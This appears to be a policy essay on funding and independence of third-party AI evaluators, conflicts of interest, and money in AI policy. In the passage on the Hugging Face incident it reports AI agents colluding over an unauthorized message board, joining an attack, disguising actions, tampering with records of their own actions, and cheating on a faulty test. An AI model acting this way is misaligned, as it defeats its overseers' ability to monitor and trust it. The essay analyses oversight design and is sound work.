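A law would compel companies to pay fees in advance, and a publicly accountable body would approve the amounts. Fees would rise with the expected work, such as the number of model families and how often they change. The sliding scale comes partly from the International Accord, under which clothing brands pay jointly for factory safety programs. An oversight body, which could be a government agency or a standalone institution, would decide which evaluators are qualified, and for what. An evaluator approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms couldn't automatically take on evaluations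 involving cyberattacks. A separately governed fund administrator, housed within the oversight body, would collect the money and assign the work. Neither companies nor evaluators could help govern the administrator.

Evaluators would then bid for each job by submitting a test plan. The bids would go to a committee whose members serve fixed terms and step aside when they have a conflict of interest. The committee would discard technically inadequate bids before comparing prices. If several good bids remained, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but could not suggest a replacement.

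The administrator would pay in installments as the evaluator finished collecting data, handed over its evidence and delivered the final report. To be paid, the evaluator would have to follow the approved plan, explain any changes and use properly certified staff. It would earn nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more faults. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't reward evaluators for findings it liked.

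Access would still be a problem, since the developer holds the model and the internal records. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes to an arbitrator whose decisions are binding. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to judge, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. The full report would go to the company and the oversight body, and the public would get a statement of the overall result, what the evaluation covered and its limitations.

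The plan includes something like the Gujarat re-checks. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. The oversight body would also review a mix of random, high-stakes and disputed evaluations, and evaluators with poor reviews would get less work. The plan also suggests slipping simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them, as some forensic laboratories do. For AI, this could mean giving an evaluator a model with a planted flaw to see whether the evaluator reports it. That would partly solve the problem that real models have no known correct results to check an evaluator's findings against.

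An administrator would probably have to re-check a larger share of the work than in Gujarat. If each piece of work has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who does ten has an 89% chance of being re-checked at least once. An AI evaluator with only two assignments a year would have a 36% chance. There are few enough frontier models that the administrator could reasonably re-check part of every evaluation.

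The plan also uses bids, whereas the experiment assigned auditors at random. Bidding is better for matching specialists to unusual work, but it gives the committee more discretion and gives evaluators a reason to please it. Unlike the experiment, the plan doesn't tie pay to accuracy. Evaluators who did better in reviews would get more work later, which might have a similar effect but would take longer.

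The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a single institution to provide accreditation, funding and independence. It says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This describes most of the paid market well, but "entirely" goes too far, because METR takes no developer money and government institutes also test models. A legislature could create one clearinghouse more easily than several new bodies, but evaluators would then depend on it for both their license and their income. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit that power by giving the administrator no part in deciding who qualifies, although both functions would still belong to one organization.

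Companies could set up a voluntary fund without waiting for a law. Under a plan in Tech Policy Press, an outside organization would manage the fund, because competitors who pool money can run into antitrust problems. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, initially played this role for the AI Safety Fund, a research fund that frontier developers and philanthropists created in 2023. But a company can leave a voluntary fund when it dislikes the results. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends the still milder step of having governments accredit evaluators and help broker their relationships with AI companies. A broker could help a little-known evaluator get work, but the company could still turn the evaluator down.

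### What the existing models leave open

Kalkar and colleagues borrow from several institutions that already partly separate the payer from the judge, though none of these removes every source of pressure.

| Model | Who pays | What separates the payer from the judge | Who can still apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US auditors | Public companies and broker-dealers | Compulsory fees set by rule | The SEC, through the budget; audit firms, by hiring inspectors |
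| Skilled-person reviews of UK financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator orders the review and can appoint the reviewer | The firm, especially if it makes the appointment |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and the motor industry | Separate committees oversee and review the research | Either funder, by withdrawing |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts | Meta | An irrevocable trust, which holds members' contracts | Meta, when the trust needs more money |
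| US drug-review fees | Drug companies | A government agency makes the decision | Congress and industry, when they renew the fees |

The PCAOB is a good model for collecting money, since companies can't refuse to pay its fees. The fees fund inspections of auditors, but public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The inspections resemble the Gujarat re-checks, without the random assignment of auditors. When Duflo and colleagues published their Gujarat results in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor in every market they knew of.

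Audit firms can get around re-checks. KPMG, one of the largest, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, so that it could revise those files before the inspections. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An AI fund would need to keep secret which evaluations it plans to re-check and restrict job moves between its staff and the evaluators.

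In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. This is useful in urgent cases because the regulator can demand a review as soon as it suspects a problem. The firm always pays, but either the firm or the regulator may appoint the reviewer. If the firm does, the arrangement is much like an ordinary contract under the regulator's oversight. Even a reviewer the regulator appoints may hope to sell the firm other services later.

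The Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers both fund the Health Effects Institute, and their interests differ, so neither can easily dictate a result. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that broadly confirmed earlier studies linking air pollution to deaths, a result industry would not have chosen. But the institute produces research and doesn't decide whether a company may sell a particular car. A developer waiting for permission to release a model would have more reason to pressure its auditor.

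Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust that it can't revoke, starting with $130 million. No one can end a Board member's contract unless the separate trustees agree, which protects a member who annoys the company. But the money eventually runs out, and only Meta has been adding more. A similar trust for AI evaluators would protect them less as the developer's next payment approached. This timing would matter less if the law required several developers to contribute.

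Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) drug reviews. No company can take its application to a more lenient agency in the United States, so the fees don't create the shopping problem that bond ratings had. But the industry can influence the program's terms, because the FDA negotiates review deadlines with it before Congress renews the program every five years. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the analysis is right, the industry affected the quality of reviews without influencing the decision on any one drug, and AI developers could do the same by lobbying over a fund's deadlines.

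### Should a government do the testing itself?

A government could fund evaluators through taxes, so they would need no fees from anyone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute, starting in November 2023, built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams. This shows that a government can recruit for this work if it makes the effort.

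In the United States, Executive Order 14409 has agencies write a secret test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the government may ask developers to hand over the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. This creates a different problem, because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps write the test and decides which models exceed its threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes giving the testing to federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These nonprofit or university-run centers have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so a developer couldn't become an important client. The NSA would still make the final decision, but it would have a technical report from another organization to consider.

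This would protect the testers from developers better than from the government. Each proposed center already works for an agency helping to carry out the order, and its future budget depends on satisfying that agency. A center that repeatedly told the NSA its threshold was wrong would risk its funding. The memo concedes that the centers are not perfectly insulated, and argues only that they would be better than an agency checking models against its own test.

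Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to detect this pressure. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, objected in August that the public would not learn the government's criteria, which companies were involved or the reasoning behind any result. A month later, the advocacy group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records through a request and a lawsuit. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". Cato's complaint is sound whatever one thinks of regulation. Some cyberattack tests have to stay secret so that developers can't train models to pass them and criminals can't learn from them, but that doesn't explain why the names of participating companies are secret.

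A private evaluator working for a pooled fund could publish more than a public tester and would be less exposed to a change of government, but it would usually lack clearance for the most sensitive tests. For classified work on weapons or cyberattacks, public testers seem hard to avoid. For most other questions, such as whether a model deceives its users, the case for private evaluators under an outside administrator is stronger.

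### Cost, delay, expertise and capture

Cost is probably the least serious objection. The research-center memo suggests a budget of $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for perhaps 15 to 30 evaluations annually. After the first year, that is about $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. These are rough guesses for one kind of test, and work inside a developer's offices could cost much more. Even $50 million is a quarter of the average yearly amount that Anthropic expects to put into evaluation capacity alongside Accenture, not counting Accenture's own investment. In Gujarat, researchers tentatively put the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, mostly from reduced pollution.

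Delay is harder to deal with. Leading developers release models about two months apart on average, according to a tracker that Kalkar and colleagues cite. If evaluators had to prepare bids and a committee had to compare them for every model, the next model might be ready before anyone had tested the last. Duflo and colleagues note that longer assignments may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An administrator could therefore assign a team to one developer for two years and have it examine every model released in that time. The team would be ready sooner, but getting to know the developer's staff over two years could make it less independent.

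People disagree about whether there are enough experts. Fortune (2026) published an argument that METR, Apollo, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and the big audit firms already have much of the necessary talent, but that the field lacks a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. NTIA (2024), a US agency that advises the president on technology policy, reported widespread concern that the workforce was inadequate. Kalkar and colleagues still think the pool of evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff.

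There may be enough evaluators to do the work but too few to give an administrator a real choice. In Gujarat, by contrast, more auditors volunteered than the researchers could use. Suppose only four organizations can assess whether a model helps with biological weapons, and three have recently worked for its developer. An administrator that excludes those three has only one left. It could accept an evaluator with a conflict and pay a second team to check the work, which costs more but is better than ignoring the conflict. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and on helping new evaluators start, but that will take years to have much effect.

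They have an interest in this. All four are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, two also with Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems, and the other two with Civitaas Insights. They argue that evaluation should extend from frontier developers to the many businesses that only use AI, and that the fund should pay for new methods. Both changes would probably bring work to organizations like theirs. The argument for separating payment from choice does not depend on their good faith, since the Gujarat results support it. Their claims about how much evaluation is needed, and of what kind, call for more caution, though they do say that many AI tools need no independent evaluation at all.

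The most worrying objection is that a developer could capture the administrator. A developer now has to influence each evaluator separately, but with a pooled fund it could affect every report by influencing the administrator alone. The Gujarat researchers raised a similar possibility about their own reform, which might have weakened over time if the people doing the re-checks had begun to collude with the auditors.

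Moore and colleagues argue that such reforms weaken because legislators promise changes after a scandal, but most of the public soon moves on while the affected companies keep lobbying. When Congress rewrote American audit law in 2002, three former SEC chairmen spoke in favor of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out. The Hugging Face incident has drawn public attention to AI evaluation for now, but a developer that accepts a strict fund today might seek softer rules in five years.

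The pooled-fund plan's safeguards include fixed terms, yearly financial audits and a publicly accountable body that approves the budget and fees. These would help, but people sympathetic to developers could still gradually fill the committee. Outsiders would notice sooner if the administrator had to publish every assignment, the qualified bids it rejected and the results of its re-checks. They could then see whether evaluators whose harsh reports held up when someone repeated the work were getting fewer jobs than lenient ones.

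## Do shared beliefs and personal ties bias evaluators?

A pooled fund would stop a developer from choosing its own evaluator, but the fund's administrator would still have to pick from a small group of people, many of whom have worked for the same companies and have similar views about what AI might do. Critics think this shared background biases the evaluators' work, but disagree about the direction.

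### Accusations from opposite sides

Some White House officials and AI executives think evaluators are too close to the top AI companies. Curi reported that other, unnamed critics had attacked some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many of its members think preventing human extinction, particularly from AI, should be a priority. An evaluator who believes this might be too quick to judge a model dangerous, while one with friends at the company that made it might be too slow.

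Bak-Coleman objects to both shared beliefs and personal ties. He says many members of the AI Evaluator Forum belong to an ecosystem that grew on effective altruist money, and that staff move freely between companies, charities and evaluators. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This explains how the ties arose but doesn't show whether they affect the evaluators' findings.

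An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), thinks evaluators are too soft. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so the adviser argues that companies should have to prove their research is safe before continuing, whereas evaluators accept that development will go on until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. This shifts the burden of proof to the public. The adviser also argues that testing achieves little without laws to stop dangerous models, and that it takes money and talent away from the campaign for such laws. Insiders reportedly told the adviser that they couldn't publicly oppose AI companies without losing access to their models. Using a web search, the adviser reported finding the word "extinction" twice on METR's site, once on Apollo's and nowhere on the UK AI Security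 Institute's. An organization eager to spread alarm would presumably use the word more often.

The critic recommends that donors consider ControlAI instead, so this argument also comes from an interested party. Others in the debate replied that legislators can more easily require testing if organizations that can do it already exist, and that evaluators' work had helped some AI laws to pass. Kalkar and colleagues list one law, in Illinois, that will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Redwood Research answered a similar charge of dependence in a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*. It said it would be disappointed to lose its official relationships with developers, but that this wouldn't threaten its survival. METR could less easily say this, because much of its recent work has taken place inside developers' offices.

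*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) in September 2026, warns of a monoculture of people and ideas, in which evaluators are too similar to one another, whichever way they lean. CDT fears that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Kalkar and colleagues have a related worry about what they call "ideological capture", and would have lawmakers, not evaluators, decide which risks call for regulation.

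A monoculture makes agreement between evaluators less reassuring. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a serious danger. Both will miss it 4% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 12% of the time if similar training and assumptions give their mistakes a correlation of 0.5. A legislator who treated the second report as independent confirmation would then underestimate the chance of a shared mistake by a factor of three.

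In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed several organizations with different viewpoints and expertise, and to let them publish their disagreements with one another and with company staff. This partly addresses the problem, but how much it helps depends on how different the organizations really are.

An evaluator that both sides accuse of bias may still be biased. It could exaggerate how dangerous AI will become while being too generous about how a familiar company handles that danger. A developer that presents itself as more responsible than its competitors might welcome both mistakes.

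### The Christiano connection

The best-known personal tie concerns the Hugging Face investigation, since one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano. The investigators finished their work at OpenAI's offices on August 16, 2026, and their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on August 26. On September 9, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported Christiano's appointment. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined the board of the foundation, which controls the company, and became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He also joined the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI.

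METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, which is consistent with these dates. But organizations seldom choose a director in two weeks, so it matters more when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the position and whether the investigator knew. Neither METR's reply nor the foundation's announcement includes this information. The test in METR's own conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". If the discussions overlapped with the investigation, most people would probably say yes.

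Christiano also had older ties to both organizations. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He said in the discussion below his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that he held no OpenAI equity, which removes one financial conflict. He is also a senior adviser at CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, a stricter rule than many evaluators apply to themselves.

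The report on the attack doesn't seem to favor OpenAI. METR found that about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had disguised some of their actions. But outsiders can't tell whether another team would have written an even harsher report.

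METR also disclosed that its investigators knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to examine future incidents, and that this affected their judgment while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but the admission supports the ControlAI critic's concern about dependence, and would do so even if nobody at METR had a personal connection to OpenAI.

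Some people in AI safety also objected to Christiano's appointment. One commenter on his statement, who had resigned from the AI safety research center Constellation, argued that AI companies had "heavily captured" the field. Christiano himself wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He has a role at a developer and fears what developers are building, so his case fits both of the main accusations against evaluators.

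### People who change jobs

Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR, and Anthropic later offered a job to a member of METR's team. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, another member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. The ControlAI critic adds that METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that two of Apollo's founders left for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

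It is harder to say how uniform the staff are. Someone who hires for METR once wrote that only two or three of its employees had previously held full-time technical jobs in AI safety. A critic replied that about half the names on the staff list were familiar from AI safety circles over the previous four to eight years. Both could be right, since people can spend years in those circles without holding such a job.

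Research on finance gives some idea of when a job change should worry readers. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Judging by other agencies' ratings of the same companies, they found that the analysts had rated their future employers too favorably before leaving. They found no such inflation in the analysts' ratings of other companies.

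But the prospect of a new job can make people stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the agency had, on the whole, enforced the rules more aggressively. Perhaps they did so because it showed their skill to future employers.

These studies suggest that the main concern is an evaluator who may soon work for the developer under review. A former employee who left years ago and sold their shares is less worrying, and may know where to look for problems. Former employees can still be loyal to old colleagues or resent them, so it is better if they don't lead an evaluation of their old team.

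### How beliefs can affect honest work

An evaluator's beliefs influence which risks it studies. METR's stated purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. This is a reasonable subject, and METR is open about its reasons for choosing it. But a legislator who read only METR's reports would learn much more about agents escaping human control than about hiring software that unfairly rejects disabled applicants, even if every report were accurate.

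Beliefs can also affect where an evaluator sets a threshold. METR reported that at least 20% of the agents in its Hugging Face data had shown clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%. METR could honestly have led with either figure. It put the lower one in its main text and the higher one in a footnote, which doesn't suggest it was trying to make the incident sound as alarming as possible.

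The wording of a question can steer readers toward a particular explanation. OpenAI asked METR to consider whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior, and METR concluded that it had. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets were impossible to attack in the intended way, and METR thought this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The evidence could support a story about hundreds of agents conspiring to deceive their examiner, or one about a faulty test that left software with no legitimate way to succeed.

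One investigator called the incident "a major warning shot" in a separate post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The post is labeled as a personal view, so readers can learn what the investigator thinks the incident means and then check whether the joint report claims more than its evidence supports.

An evaluator's expectations may matter most in the decision to stop looking. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, but each method of testing for it has a 10% chance of revealing it. An evaluator who tries five methods has a 41% chance of finding the ability, and one who tries thirty has a 96% chance. Someone who expects the model to be harmless may stop after five methods find nothing, whereas someone who is worried will probably keep going.

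Persistence can also produce false alarms. If a model is harmless but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting danger, twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Readers therefore need to know how many methods the evaluator tried, including the ones that found nothing. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI then invited METR back and supplied more, for a total of about 1,300, and METR significantly expanded and revised its report. If METR had stopped after the second visit, it would have published a less detailed report in equally good faith.

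### Is a belief a conflict of interest?

In medicine, Bero and Grundy argue in *Why Having a (Non)Financial Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) that a researcher's beliefs are not a conflict of interest. Every researcher has beliefs, training and personal experience that influence their work, and they can't get rid of these the way they can decline a company's money. There is also substantial evidence that commercial funding biases research in a consistent direction. Bero and Grundy warn that if universities and journals label every conviction a conflict, they will distract attention from money and may exclude people whose experience is useful. They would deal with beliefs by including people with different perspectives and asking researchers to reflect openly on how their own perspective shapes their work.

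Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth disagree in *Dangers of Neglecting Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Health and Medicine* (2018). They argue that non-financial interests can also distort judgment and cause serious harm, and that institutions shouldn't ignore them just because they are harder to define or manage. In *Disclosures in Nutrition Research* (2018), Ioannidis and Trepanowski argue that nutrition researchers should disclose their advocacy and any strict diet they follow, such as a vegan one, when it is relevant to their research.

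For beliefs about AI, Bero and Grundy have the better argument. If an agency excluded everyone who thinks AI could cause human extinction, it would leave the work to people who think it couldn't, and they would bring their own bias. Some people may hold their belief because of the evidence. A doctor who concludes from years of research that smoking kills is still fit to study tobacco. Officials could also easily turn a required declaration of beliefs into a political test, rejecting anyone they could label an effective altruist regardless of the quality of their work.

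But it's hard to separate beliefs from money completely. If an evaluator's donors all want to prevent extinction, a researcher who stops believing in the danger may have to look for another job. The researcher therefore has a financial interest in continuing to believe in it, which an agency can treat like any other financial interest.

Unlike a belief, a marriage or close friendship involves a particular person at a particular company, so an evaluator can assign someone else to the work without excluding a whole point of view. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) summarizes a conflict policy that commits Apollo to recusing anyone with a financial interest in the organization under evaluation. The summary mentions neither beliefs nor personal relationships, although Apollo published only some details of the policy. Bero and Grundy's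 argument is a good reason to leave out beliefs, but an evaluator should have a rule about spouses.

### What outsiders can check

Readers can look at how an evaluator treats evidence, even though they can't observe its beliefs. One useful sign is whether the evaluator decided before testing what result would change its conclusion. If it published its methods and thresholds in advance, it had less freedom to adjust them after seeing the results. A group that exists to campaign for a ban on superintelligence, or against any regulation of AI, has already settled on its recommendation. It may still have good arguments, but readers learn little from the fact that its latest study supports them.

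Another sign is whether an evaluator publishes results that conflict with what its staff and supporters would expect. METR did this in 2025 with *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterward they believed the reduction had been 20%. But they took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 39%.

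METR prominently published the result of its trial on whether AI makes programmers faster, which skeptics of rapid AI progress often cite. METR worries that AI will speed up AI research, so one might have expected it to welcome the opposite result. A month later, it also published notes on how it weighs tradeoffs when communicating surprising findings. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show how much AI helps programmers now.

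METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result ruled out that AI made no difference.

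METR decided the design no longer worked. Some programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR thought the true speedup was likely larger than its estimates and said it would change the design.

METR's caveats both times suggested that AI was more useful than the headline figure implied. In the first trial, it warned that the slowdown might not apply to other programmers, less familiar projects or later tools. A reader could be suspicious because these caveats suited what METR already believed, but METR gave reasons that readers could assess and published the estimates it distrusted.

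The trial is good evidence that METR will publish a result it didn't expect. It is weaker evidence of how METR would handle an unwelcome finding about a company it depends on for access, because the programmers in the trial had no control over METR's future work.

An evaluator can also work with people who disagree with it. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, which Bak-Coleman describes as funded by effective altruists, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptical of the danger. Neither group changed its views much over eight weeks of discussion. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%.

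The participants had more success identifying evidence that would matter to them. One of the most useful questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap.

An evaluator could apply this method to its own tests. Before starting, it could ask a skeptic and someone more worried than its own staff to approve the test plan and write down what each possible result would mean to them. It could then publish their comments, including any objections, with the findings. If both had agreed beforehand that a test was fair, the side that disliked the result would find it harder to blame it on the evaluator's beliefs.

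## Who funds AI policy organizations, and does the money shape their work?

Think tanks and advocacy groups give most of their work away, so they depend on outside funding. In AI policy, many funders have firm views about what the law should be, and some own shares in the companies it would regulate. Funding has also grown so fast since 2024 that older descriptions of it are out of date.

### Where the money comes from

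Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest donor to AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors. Its AI safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient says it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover technical research, security and bringing people into the field, with no separate total for policy work, so it is hard to estimate how much reaches think tanks.

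Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

The field is becoming less dependent on a single donor, but one of the new donors, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI. *AI safety funder bulletin*, which relies partly on its compiler's estimates, lists nearly $1.8 billion in expected funding for 2026. Coefficient accounts for a little over half of that, down from more than 70% of the 2025 total. Longview Philanthropy is second, with about $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation is third, with $250 million.

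Donations from Anthropic's staff could soon change the funding of AI policy organizations again. The company's shares began trading in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock to charity, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more at $95 a share. The seven cofounders have separately promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the initial price, though Anthropic's filing describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

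Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI policy. If 1% of the employees' pledges and the company's match went there, that would be about $760 million, more than twice what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* says that nonprofits close to effective altruism could benefit most, and reports disagreement about whether that would be good. A nonprofit that expects these gifts will have some reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise, even if no donor mentions it.

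Technology companies also pay for policy work directly. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labor market. Google, Amazon and other companies support the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of frontier models. The group says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. Companies' gifts to think tanks are harder to add up because many think tanks disclose them only in broad ranges.

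AI money has most recently gone into elections through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Most of these super PACs belong to two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

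Leading the Future raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. Four people gave nearly all of it, $12.5 million each: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; his wife, Anna; and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that donors to the opposing network, Public First, included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic's executives and employees gave much of the $3.4 million that one Public First committee raised in the second quarter. Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, lost a primary there after the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him.

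Each network also has a nonprofit that campaigns on policy. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology money in politics. The other network's nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given it $40 million in total, on condition that the money isn't used to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026).

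Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that this condition surprised people who had expected the gift to pay for political advertising. The condition may matter less than it seems to, because Anthropic's gift frees other donors' money for campaigns if Public First Action would have paid for its educational work anyway and those donors haven't set similar conditions.

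Government funding is older and gets less attention. RAND, one of the largest American research institutes, gets most of its income from federal agencies. Britain has an £11 million fund for new methods of AI assurance. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes it as part of a government plan for a credible and scalable assurance market. A group that depends on such grants is unlikely to conclude that AI assurance doesn't work.

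### Four ways money can affect policy work

Money can affect policy work in several ways, and they leave different evidence. Critics often allege one of them, that a donor "bought" a think tank's position.

| Channel | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Donors choose groups that already agree with them | The group held the same position before its first grant |
| Agenda-setting | Donors pay for work on some subjects and not others | Researchers take up a subject when money arrives and leave when it stops |
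| Self-censorship | Staff drop or soften work that might annoy a donor | Abandoned drafts, internal emails, anonymous surveys, interviews with former staff |
| Interference | A donor asks for a change or punishes a refusal | Messages, contract terms, or a grant that ends soon after criticism |

Donors' choices about whom to fund can mislead a legislator even when everyone is honest. Suppose 40 analysts study AI law, and they are evenly split on whether to license frontier developers. Donors pay all 20 supporters to write and testify full time, but only five of the opponents. The legislator then hears four supporters for every opponent, although the experts are still evenly split and none has changed their mind.

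To find out whether grants change groups' positions or just go to groups that already agree with the donor, a researcher could compare groups that narrowly won a grant with groups that narrowly missed one. If only the winners later moved toward the donor's position, the grant probably contributed to the change. Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI policy groups. A funder would have to share its rejected applications, and few would want to.

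Funders' influence on research agendas is easier to observe because they are open about it. Coefficient considers it part of its job to help create organizations it thinks should exist but don't. It also encourages existing grantees to propose bigger plans, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has published a list of priorities that includes speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Anthropic's labor-market funding similarly directs research toward its chosen subject. These practices don't dictate what researchers conclude, but they affect how many people work on each question.

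Self-censorship is probably worst where a group can't replace its main donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026. Coefficient describes renewing its support for Epoch with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four. It also describes recommending more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which spent only $2.9 million in 2024. Neither organization could easily replace that much money, though large multi-year grants offer some protection.

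### What studies of donors have found

Some of the best evidence on donors and policy comes from American regulation. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues matched large companies' charitable grants with the comments that companies and nonprofits filed on proposed federal rules. Shortly after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' were. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's view.

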